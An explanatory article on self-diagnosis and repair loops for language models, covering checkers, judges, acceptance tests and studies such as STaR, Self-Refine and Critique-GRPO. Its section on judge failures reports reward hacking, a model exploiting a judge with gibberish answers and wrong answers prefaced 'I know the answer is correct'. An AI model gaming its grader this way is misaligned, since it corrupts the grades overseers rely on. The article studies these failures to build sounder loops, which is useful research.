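# Self-diagnosis and repair loops in AI models

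## The loop and its parts

A self-diagnosis and repair loop is a procedure for improving an AI model using a record of its own mistakes. The model answers a set of problems, and a program or another model grades the answers. A person or a model, often the one being repaired, then diagnoses the cause of the failures and makes a change meant to remove it. The change is kept only if it passes a test. One pass through these steps is called a round. The models are nearly always large language models, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time, or agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as web search or a code interpreter.

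Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the interest in such loops. Expert-written training data is expensive and hard to produce in bulk, and once a model nears human level in a field, it has less to learn from human corrections. They count a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when other models or outside checking programs take part, so the word "self" is a poor guide to how much of the work the model did.

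### One round, with numbers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 arithmetic word problems right and fails the other 40. Each problem comes with a reference answer, which is an answer known to be right and supplied from outside the loop. A checker, meaning a fixed program that grades by rule, pulls the final number out of the model's worked solution and compares it with the reference. Where no rule will do, as with an essay, a judge does the grading instead: a language model, possibly the same one that wrote the answer. (Checkers and judges go wrong in different ways.)

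Grading produces an evaluation report. The least informative report is a single score, such as 60%, and even that can depend on the testing program. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, cites an older model, LLaMA 65B, that scores 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU under one program and 48.8 under another. Anyone who switched between those programs halfway through a round would see the score change by about 15 points even if the model stayed the same.

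An engineer who sees only a score of 60% learns that something is wrong but not where to look, so a better report has an entry for every question. The format in *Every Eval Ever* records the question, the reference answer, how the program extracted the model's answer, and the score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds details such as the benchmark's version, since benchmarks change. The most detailed report would also include the model's full reasoning, the type of error, and a measure of confidence, perhaps a probability that the model outputs or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

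Diagnosis starts from those entries. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models' mathematical errors by type and counts 185 failures to understand the problem, 135 slips in arithmetic or algebra, and 32 mistakes about theorems or concepts. It also includes a class for cases where the model was right and the dataset was wrong. Suppose the 40 failures here divide similarly into 20 misread problems, 14 slips, 4 wrong formulas, and 2 errors in the answer key.

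A diagnosis states what causes a group of failures, specifically enough to guide a change. "Misreads problems" is too vague to suggest what to change. If 13 of those 20 solutions never use a condition that the problem states late ("half of them came back the next day"), then "misses conditions stated late" is specific enough. A diagnosis may also be false, and a model that sorts the failures itself can easily group them poorly. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled errors on questions from three mathematics datasets, and vague or overly broad categories made their labels inconsistent.

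The easiest repair is to add a line to the prompt, the standing text that the model reads before each problem, instructing it to list every condition before calculating. To see whether this helps, the engineer runs the old and new prompts on the same 100 fresh problems. The model gets 61 right with the old prompt and 69 with the new one. Twelve answers change from wrong to right, and four change from right to wrong. Those four are regressions, problems the model could solve before the repair but not after it.

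A net gain of eight is encouraging but hardly proof that the new line helps. If the line made no difference, each of the sixteen changed answers would be equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and twelve or more would become right about once in 26 tries. A cautious engineer would run more problems before keeping the line. This comparison is the acceptance test, however many problems it uses.

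The fresh problems are held out, meaning that nobody used them to make the repair or to choose among repairs. This condition is easy to break by accident. An engineer who tries ten prompts on the same 100 problems and keeps the best one has used those problems to choose, so the winning score is partly due to luck. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that repairs its own checkers and instructions while doing research on recommendation software. The system guards against a related danger by preventing the agent that writes the repairs from altering the acceptance rules or the test cases. Those cases include past successes as well as the failures the agent is trying to fix.

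*EvalRx* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing and repairing AI models, describes a real round much like this one on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. The repair had the model transcribe the chart first and then zoom in to refine its reading. Accuracy on held-out cases rose from 49.2% to 79.7%, with 45 cases fixed and six broken, which is consistent with a test of 128 cases. With that many cases and so many more fixed than broken, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck.

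### What a repair can change

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on the text it is given. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and memory around the weights, and the code that connects them. A repair can change any of these, and which one it changes mostly determines how long the repair lasts.

| What the repair changes | In the example | How long it lasts |
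|---|---|---|
| The present answer | The model rereads its solution and corrects it | Until the conversation ends |
| A prompt or memory | A standing line asks for a list of conditions | As long as the text stays in use |
| The rest of the scaffold | A calculator does the sums | Until someone edits the code |
| The training data | Solutions that use every condition join the training set | No effect until someone trains on them |
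| The weights | Further training makes the habit part of the model | Until later training overwrites it |

Longer-lasting isn't automatically better, since a bad change lasts just as long as a good one.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write text like the examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and damage abilities the model already had. A less demanding option is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay frozen. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a common kind, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), to store what an agent learns from a failed task. For a model with 27 billion weights, each adapter adds at most about 0.02% more weights, takes up about 85 megabytes, and trains in about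 a minute and a half on one high-end chip. The agent can load and unload adapters at will, but it has to pick the right one, because it performed worse with a mismatched adapter than with none.

Reinforcement learning needs only grades, not example solutions. The model attempts a problem, the checker or judge grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. In one widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's grade with the grades of the others. If the answers are all wrong or all right, their grades are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

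Such a group is possible because a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, which is called sampling, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to choose among eight sampled answers is a majority vote, which selects the final answer that comes up most often. Some loops then train on that answer as though it were correct, and it is then called a pseudo-label. This process needs no reference answer, but if the model makes the same mistake in five of the eight answers, the mistake wins the vote.

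A model can also edit its own weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model its graded answers on practice problems, access to its own weights, and a way to run itself with and without an edit. The model could not use gradients, the calculations that normally guide training. Many of its failures were answers cut off at the length limit, including one that repeated a single sentence 549 times. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit came from one of eight sessions, five of which ended with the model withdrawing its edit, so the loop relied heavily on its acceptance test.

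### Where the idea comes from

Similar but simpler loops came earlier. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions with known answers, threw away the reasoning that led to wrong answers, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write new reasoning but training from the original weights each time. A model learns nothing this way from problems it never solves, so for those they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

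STaR raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a small model even then, from 3.1% to 10.7% on grade-school word problems. The same model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning reached 5.8%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. However, the filter checked only final answers. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess goes into the training set. In the terms used above, STaR had grading and repair but no diagnosis, because it had no step for finding out why an answer had failed.

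Two papers from 2023 had models write out the diagnosis and left the weights unchanged. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, up to four times. The criticism step is self-critique, a model's written assessment of its own answer, made without a checker or a reference. On a task that asks for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. On mathematics it barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the errors were hard to find. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains passed five points once an outside source could identify the wrong answers.

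*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) started from that kind of outside signal. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and stored it in a memory that it read before trying again. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the signal could come from a crude rule, triggered when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. Over repeated trials the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. On questions about Wikipedia articles, written notes added eight points over simply showing the model its last attempt. However, those retries depended on exact-match grading against the true answers, which isn't possible for a new question whose answer isn't known.

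### Correcting answers, improving models, improving the improver

"Self-improvement" can mean three goals that need very different evidence. The most modest is to correct an answer. Self-Refine does this, but the next conversation starts from the same model as before. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that saving the corrected answer doesn't change this unless the correction also changes something reusable.

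A larger goal is to improve the model, or its scaffold, as measured by a fixed test. STaR is an example, and so is the new line in the prompt. The improvement carries over to later problems, but the procedure that found the repair does not change.

The largest is to improve that procedure, so that later rounds produce better repairs than earlier ones did. The usual name is recursive self-improvement. Liu and colleagues write a round as

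$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; \Phi_k),$$

where $X_k$ is the thing under repair in round $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback, and $I_k$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In an ordinary loop $X$ gets better and $I$ stays the same. In a recursive one $I$ gets better too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) draws nearly the same lines under the names local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development.

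A rising score isn't enough to distinguish the last two ambitions, because a fixed improver can also produce gains round after round. Researchers could distinguish them by giving the early and late improvers the same starting model and the same budget, then comparing the repaired models on held-out problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies in full to see how often researchers do this. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points on equal budgets.

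Most of the field is pursuing less ambitious goals. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. It puts 393 under improvement during use, which includes revised answers, memory and scaffolds, and 340 under training on the model's own output. Another 318 concern graders, 139 the automation of AI research, and 60 theory, limits and safety. A separate scale describes how changes are validated: by a person who reviews each one, by an automatic signal with people auditing the outcomes, or by nobody outside the system.

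The survey calls a loop bounded if it improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended if the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded loops. The system that the survey considers closest to a fully closed loop ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model with no human involved, but people had still set its objective.

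"Nearly all" is a judgment based on the literature rather than a count, and the boundaries of the sample are imprecise. Keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts did most of the sorting, and one person made the corrections. By the survey's estimate, about 54 of the papers are only peripherally relevant. These problems seem unlikely to overturn such a lopsided result. A more serious gap is that the sample includes work from the leading AI companies only if they chose to publish it, and those companies probably have the most advanced loops.

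## Choosing fixed rules or the model's own critique

Every round of a repair loop involves four decisions: whether an answer is right, what kind of error a wrong answer contains, which repair to try, and whether to keep it. An engineer can write fixed code for these decisions or leave them to the model, and most real loops do some of each. The choice matters because code and models make different mistakes, and mistakes in one round carry into the next.

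In the earlier example, a model failed 40 of 100 arithmetic problems. A fully rule-based loop finds these failures with a checker that compares the final numbers with the reference answers. Another program then runs a list of tests on each failure. It labels a solution "cut off" if it stops at the length limit, "unit error" if the answer is exactly 60 or 100 times too large, and "arithmetic slip" if recomputing the written sums gives a different result. Everything else is "unclassified". A lookup table turns the most common label into a repair, such as a higher length limit or a calculator, and the loop keeps the repair if it fixes enough more held-out problems than it breaks. The same failures always lead to the same repair, and anyone can read the code to see why. But most of the 20 misread problems would end up as "unclassified", because no simple program can tell that a solution ignored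 a condition.

In a loop based entirely on self-critique, the model rereads its own solutions, marks them right or wrong, describes the errors, proposes a change, and decides whether the new version is better. It might well notice that a solution ignores a condition in the problem, such as "half of them came back the next day". The loop needs no reference answers, so it can work on essays, advice and other answers that no program can grade. But a model that misread a problem while solving it may misread it again while grading, and then the later steps never address the error.

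A system can combine fixed rules with a model's critique in several ways. A checker can grade the output while the model explains the failures, or a model can propose changes that are kept only if they pass fixed tests. The system can also apply rules first and let a model overturn the result in certain cases.

### What each grader lets into the training set

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct, and the loop will fine-tune the model on whatever passes the checker. The error rates here are illustrative, although the checker's matches an average researchers have measured for real checkers.

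Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 300 of them right. A checker that rejects 14% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones keeps 258 answers, all of them right. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones keeps more answers, 380, but only 240 of them (63%) are right.

Training on the answers the checker accepts teaches the model to solve problems correctly, but biases it towards answers in the expected form. The 42 lost answers tend to be the long or unusual ones, so the model sees too few examples of that kind. Losing a random sample of the same size would hardly matter. The effect is worse in reinforcement learning, because each lost answer gets a failing grade and the model learns to avoid a method that worked.

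More than a third of the answers in the judge's set, 140 in total, are wrong. Because these answers were convincing enough to pass the judge, training on them makes the model more likely to give convincing wrong answers. If the model is its own judge, many of the 140 will contain errors it already tends to make, and training will reinforce those errors.

The result also depends on how hard the problems are. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge passes a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of right answers in the set it keeps is

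$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

With the same two graders as before, this gives:

| Right answers out of 1,000 | Checker keeps | Judge keeps | Right share of the judge's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 516 | 560 | 86% |
| 300 | 258 | 380 | 63% |
| 100 | 86 | 260 | 31% |

So a judge that looks adequate on easy problems can be useless on hard ones, even if it is no worse at judging them. This matters because repair loops are meant for problems the model mostly fails.

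One compromise is to have a judge review the answers the checker rejects, which in the example are 42 right answers and 700 wrong ones. The judge above would rescue about 34 of the right answers but also accept 140 wrong ones, which is a bad trade. A judge that passed only 1% of wrong answers would rescue the same 34 and accept only seven wrong ones. A second look is therefore worthwhile only if the judge very rarely passes a wrong answer, and the easiest way to ensure that is to show it the reference answer.

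### Early tests of self-critique

Self-Refine and Reflexion had made self-correction look promising in 2023. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested how much that promise depended on reference answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds of correction. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

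GPT-3.5 solved 75.9% of 1,319 grade-school word problems before revising its answers. Its accuracy rose to 84.3% when reference answers were used to decide when to stop revising, and fell to 74.7% when they weren't. GPT-4, on a sample of 200 problems, went from 95.5% to 97.5% with reference answers and to 89.0% without them. Llama 2, an open-weight model, dropped from 62.0% to 36.5% without them. Rewording the request for criticism changed the size of the losses, but no wording improved accuracy on these problems.

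Stopping once the model is right protects correct answers from revision, so the score can only go up. That can look like skill at self-correction even when there is none. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when reference answers determined when to stop. But each question has five options, and picking at random among those not yet tried would raise the score to about 88% after two retries, which is nearly all of the gain without any critique. Without references, the score fell to 41.8%, apparently because the wrong options look plausible and asking the model to review its answer nudged it towards one of them.

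Huang, Chen and colleagues also checked two other explanations for earlier gains. The first was that self-correction uses more computation than a single answer. Three copies of a model criticising each other's solutions reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. The second was that the request for feedback contained instructions missing from the original prompt. On Self-Refine's sentence-writing task, correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% with the original prompts. A better first prompt scored 81.8% without correction, and adding correction lowered that to 75.1%.

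*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's self-critique with a checker that is never wrong, using 100 instances of each of four tasks and allowing up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no linked pair matches. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised vocabulary. The last column below shows the results when GPT-4 got no feedback and tried up to 25 times, stopping when the checker accepted an answer.

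| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Checker reports only "wrong" | Checker names the first error | Up to 25 tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

Self-critique failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. In the loop, GPT-4 would reject a correct answer, generate another, and eventually run out of rounds with a worse one. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and self-critique improved the results.

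GPT-4 approved 5 of the 118 right colourings and 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so only 17% of the colourings it approved were right, compared with 24% of all the colourings it saw. A training set built from its approvals would therefore have contained a larger share of wrong colourings than one chosen at random. Its judgments also sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. Given expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct.

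Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and having a reliable checker. Results on three of the four tasks support this. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 blind tries. Perhaps feedback helps once a model is fairly good at a task, although one task is weak evidence for that.

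All four tasks are easy to check with a short program, which favours the checker. The results are weaker evidence about tasks for which no such program exists. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so current models may misjudge their own work at different rates.

### Later models and training on critiques

Some newer results are more favorable to self-critique. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors within the same answer and without outside feedback. This is probably easier than finding natural errors, because a model can more easily spot a mistake that it wouldn't have made.

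Training gives a clearer comparison. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of GRPO mentioned earlier, that the model learns nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. In its method, Critique-GRPO, the model writes seven answers. If none is right, a critic explains the failures, and the model uses the explanations to rewrite its answers. One rewritten answer, preferably a right one, joins the original seven, and the model trains on all eight.

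The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2 |
| GRPO with a checker's grades | 63.8 |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique without reference answers | 66.1 |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique with reference answers | 68.1 |
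| Critique-GRPO, with GPT-4o as the critic | 68.3 |

A model that graded and criticised its own work did better than one trained on a checker's grades. Reference answers added another two points, and using GPT-4o as the critic instead of the model itself made almost no difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the title of the 2023 paper.

Self-critique has a smaller effect than the table suggests, however, because Critique-GRPO also changes the training formula. A version of GRPO with some of those changes and no critiques scored 64.5, which reduces the advantage of self-critique without references from 2.3 points to 1.6. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues added the changes one at a time, with GPT-4o as the critic. Together, the changes raised the average score from 41.2 to 47.1. Adding a critique-guided rewrite contributed only 0.6 points, while giving extra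 weight to unfamiliar correct answers among the rewrites contributed 3.1. Some of that 3.1-point gain is also due to the critiques, since they helped produce the rewrites. The scores are also the best that each run reached, and identifying the best point in a run requires reference answers.

One plausible reason self-critique helps in training, though it did harm in the 2023 tests, is that a bad critique does less damage. In the 2023 tests, a mistaken critique could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Critique-GRPO triggers a rewrite only after every answer in a group has failed, so there is usually no right answer to replace. If reference answers are available, a bad rewrite also gets a failing grade. Without them, the protection is weaker because the model may grade its own bad rewrite as correct.

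Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an explanation adds to a grade, using problems that Qwen2.5-7B still failed on all four tries after ordinary training. The model solved about 7% of them when told its answer was wrong, and did no better when also given the correct final answer. With a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o, it solved 55%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 9%, 11% and 20%. Some of the benefit may come from giving away the solution, since the paper's example critique explains the correct approach and ends with the correct answer. Even so, the results favour having a checker decide which answers are wrong and a model explain why.

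### How checkers fail

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied the graders used in reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the method used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They tested three popular mathematics checkers on answers from four training datasets. They treated GPT-4o's grades as correct, and these agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 1,000.

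Answers that a checker passed were right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four datasets. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of them. Usually, the rejected answer was in a form that nobody had written a rule for. A program may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle of 0.5π with 90 degrees.

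The checkers also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. In a loop, this means the checker becomes less accurate as the model improves, and marks some of the model's new successes as failures. An engineer who sees the score level off might conclude that the model has stopped learning when the checker just can't parse its answers.

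*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the training of a reasoning model, describes an easy precaution. The developers tried several checkers on a small set of problems, inspected the results by hand, and dropped two checkers as a result. The one they used, Math-Verify, could still misgrade unusual formats and problems with several answers. It can even parse the reference answer incorrectly, in which case it will reject every correct solution to that problem.

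*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with checkers to models trained with judges that can see the reference answer. A strong judge mattered much more when the answers were hard to verify. For short numerical answers, a loop may need only a checker.

Fixed rules for diagnosis and repair, like rules for grading, only cover the types of error their author thought of, so the author's expectations also shape the repairs. Unexpected kinds of failure are labeled "unclassified" or, worse, put in the nearest wrong category. Counting the unclassified failures in each round is a simple way to notice gaps in the rules, but it won't reveal the failures that were misclassified.

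### How judges fail

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tried the second look described above. A checker graded each answer, and a small judge with 1.5 billion weights, which could see the reference answer, reviewed those the checker rejected. Adding the judge raised the share of right answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of all accepted answers were still right. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of grading. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the checker alone and 57.3 with both. Adding the judge increased training time by about a quarter.

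Fine-tuning the judge then made it more accurate. Among the answers the checker rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its approvals were more often correct too. Yet the model trained with this better judge reached only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the model had learned to exploit the judge, which passed answers consisting of a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The model's training grades rose sharply while the quality of its answers fell, and training eventually collapsed. This is called reward hacking, where a model gets better at earning grades without getting better at the task.

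Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with deceptive ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested this by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "I know the answer is correct" fooled the original judge 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0% of the time. The original judge was also vulnerable to several other tricks, but the model in training never exploited them. The researchers suspect it wasn't strong enough to find them. If so, a judge that wasn't exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a stronger model.

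Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but a mathematics specialist with 72 billion weights passed 12.0% of the deceptive answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general-purpose judge of the same size. Format seems to matter at least as much as size. Judges that gave only a verdict, without writing out their reasoning first, were almost immune, and one with about 3 billion weights stayed in close agreement with GPT-4o throughout a training run. A deceptive answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, but that reasoning would also be useful for diagnosis, so a loop may need one model to grade and another to explain.

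All these judges could see the reference answer. A model grading itself without one has a harder job and, presumably, more weaknesses to exploit.

Judges can also be biased without anyone trying to fool them. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can be swayed by the order of the answers and tend to favour their own writing. The second bias is especially harmful in self-critique, where the judge assesses only its own writing. A judge may also mistake style for quality. *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rated 82.6% of 192,000 training examples as low-quality. The low ratings had a lot to do with length, as the answers averaged 20 characters. When the researchers removed the worst-rated group, the trained model's average score fell by 0.64 points. If the judge is the model in training, its standards can also drift from round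 to round.

### Systems that mix the two

AskALCF is a support system for people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. Its chatbot answers questions from the documentation, and a separate program diagnoses failed answers. The program checks 28 rules in a fixed order and assigns the cause given by the first rule that matches. Rules about broken tools come first so that the program doesn't attribute an outage to the chatbot.

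The most useful rules depend on whether the passages the chatbot retrieved contained enough to answer the user and, if not, whether the information was anywhere in the documentation. If the passages were sufficient but the answer was still wrong, the model is usually at fault. If the information was in the documentation but the chatbot didn't retrieve it, the search is at fault. If the documentation lacked the information, it needs to be added. Language models help determine which case applies, but the rules turn their findings into a diagnosis.

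A judge then reviews the diagnosis and can search the documentation for evidence that the chatbot never saw. It can overturn the results of only seven of the 28 rules, because those are the ones whose evidence it can check itself. When it disagrees with any other rule, the system records the disagreement for a person to review.

Jiang and colleagues compared several arrangements on 45 held-out conversation turns that experts had diagnosed. The rules alone agreed with the experts on 64% of turns, while the judge alone and the mixture each agreed on 71%. The difference is only three turns, so it isn't strong evidence that the judge helps, and there is no sign that the mixture beats the judge alone. On these and 99 other turns, the judge alone wrongly diagnosed missing documentation once, and the mixture did so five times. The developers chose the mixture because they could inspect the conditions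 for overturning a rule and predict what would happen if the judge got worse, which are reasonable grounds but separate from accuracy.

They also tried letting the judge override the rules whenever it reported high confidence. This worked less well, at 67%, partly because the judge's reported confidence was often highest when its answer already matched that of the rules. The judge was most useful where the rules had relied on weak or missing evidence, because it could look for more.

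People still propose and approve the changes to this system. After three accepted changes, agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 turns, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 that were held out. Nine other changes failed their tests. Most of those were meant to alter the judge's conclusions without giving it new evidence.

AskALCF also shows that fixed rules can give different diagnoses from one run to the next. One step uses a language model to turn each question into several searches. Two identical runs produced different searches for all 78 questions tested, which changed 16% of the final diagnoses. The developers dealt with this by storing the searches and reusing them. Any loop whose rules depend on a model's output needs something similar, or its diagnoses will change between identical runs.

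MM-DataLoop repairs the training data of a small model that answers questions about images. Its rules define five tags for describing failures: an answer in the wrong format, a claim that the image or known facts don't support, a missing reasoning step, a shift in the length of answers, and a poor mix of tasks in the training data. A language model helps assign the tags and suggest changes to the data, and researchers take part in the decisions. The system saves errors that fit no tag for later review.

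Fixed tags make it possible to compare rounds, but several of them describe a symptom without identifying its cause. An answer can skip a step because the training examples skip steps or because the question was too hard, and these causes need different repairs.

Over 34 rounds, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 57.72 to 63.04. The same benchmarks guided the search, so some of that gain is probably luck or overfitting. As a control, Peng and colleagues compared eight consecutive guided rounds with two sets of eight random changes to the same starting data. The best guided round scored 62.95, and the best from each random set scored 62.64 and 62.73. On average, the guided rounds did slightly worse than the random ones. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, so there is no good evidence that diagnosis helped the system choose better repairs.

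Fixed rules helped prevent a known fault from returning. In the third round, the training data had image markers in the wrong place. The researchers added an automatic check for this before the sixth round, and the error does not recur in the records up to round 31.

Rules and models can also act as independent checks. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design that follows the strictest verdict and treats a missing verdict as a reason for caution. It reports results from a hackathon project that used this design to pay invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that the system should not have paid, the model alone paid 178, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held up seven of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with two for the model alone. It would probably let some bad invoices through in new cases, since an earlier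 version let through 29 of 600.

This is the reverse of giving rejected answers a second look, where one approval is enough. The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A training set can tolerate a few wrong answers if that brings in many right ones, but damaging a working system with a bad repair may do much more harm than discarding a good one. How the loop treats missing verdicts matters just as much. Handschuh and colleagues mention one hackathon system that recorded a "yes" whenever it couldn't reach its judge.

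Models can also help people who write rules find problems they have missed. In a pilot study, Handschuh and colleagues gave a model 20 rule changes, each with a stated reason and the decisions it would alter. In ten of them, one decision contradicted the reason. The model reviewed every change three times. It found the contradiction in 29 of the 30 reviews of the contradictory changes, and reported no problem in 29 of the 30 reviews of the sound ones. The contradictions were plain and the changes short, so real rule books would be harder to review.

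### When to use which

A rule-based checker is the better grader when there are reference answers or tests that a program can run, and correct answers come in only a few forms. Even then, it is worth reading perhaps a hundred rejected answers by hand, and again whenever the model improves. If many of them are correct and adding rules won't fix the problem, a judge model that sees the reference answer should review the rejected answers. The judge should preferably give only a verdict, and the engineer should test it on gibberish and empty answers before training begins.

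Where no program can grade the answers, some kind of judge must. The judge needs testing first, on a few hundred problems with known answers and about the same difficulty as the real ones, to measure how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are close, its verdicts are no use for guiding repairs. If the model grades its own answers, a majority vote over the same number of answers is a good alternative, at least where answers are short enough to compare. It is simpler, and it beat multi-agent debate in the 2023 tests.

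The case for using a model is stronger in diagnosis. Rules work well for failures that leave a clear trace, such as a broken tool or a cut-off answer, and for faults that have happened before. Recognizing a misread condition or a bad plan takes some understanding of the text, so a model's explanation can add a lot of useful information to a grade. A wrong explanation also does limited harm if a checker grades the result of the repair.

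Whether to accept a repair should be the last decision handed over to the model. Every later round builds on any bad repair that gets through, and the model that proposed a repair is poorly placed to judge it. If a checker exists, comparing the old and new versions mostly means counting passes and failures. Without one, the next best choice is a person or a separate judge whose verdicts the model has never trained on.

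## Finding the cause of a failure

Even a list of every failed task may not show what to change. If an agent fails to produce a report, the calculation behind it may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished the calculation but stopped without saving the file. These failures need different repairs. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight broad categories and then grouped the same failures by cause. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category fell into 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action and never taken it, while others had kept researching until the run ended. The groups are very small, so 163 probably overstates the number of distinct causes, but even a handful would need more than one repair.

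### What makes a diagnosis usable

The earlier diagnosis, that a model misses conditions stated late in a problem, is useful because it can be tested. Anyone can mark the problems that have a late condition. If the diagnosis is right, moving the condition to the first sentence should fix many of those problems and make little difference to the others. If the model still fails with the condition in the first sentence, the diagnosis is wrong. "The model reasons carelessly" is useless by comparison, because it fits every failure equally well and no result would count against it.

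Language models can explain any failure fluently, so people can easily accept an explanation that nobody has tested. A common shortcut is to give a model the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) tried this with GPT-4o, which chose the same step as human annotators in only 6% of cases. Numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions raised agreement to 24%.

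Part of the trouble was that the annotators' own answers were doubtful in 14 of the 29 cases Ma and colleagues reviewed. Many runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so no single step was to blame. On the 15 clear cases, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time. Better records also help. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) reports 85.0% agreement for a system that first works out how information and control pass between steps. It reports about 45–52% for existing methods, but takes those figures from other papers.

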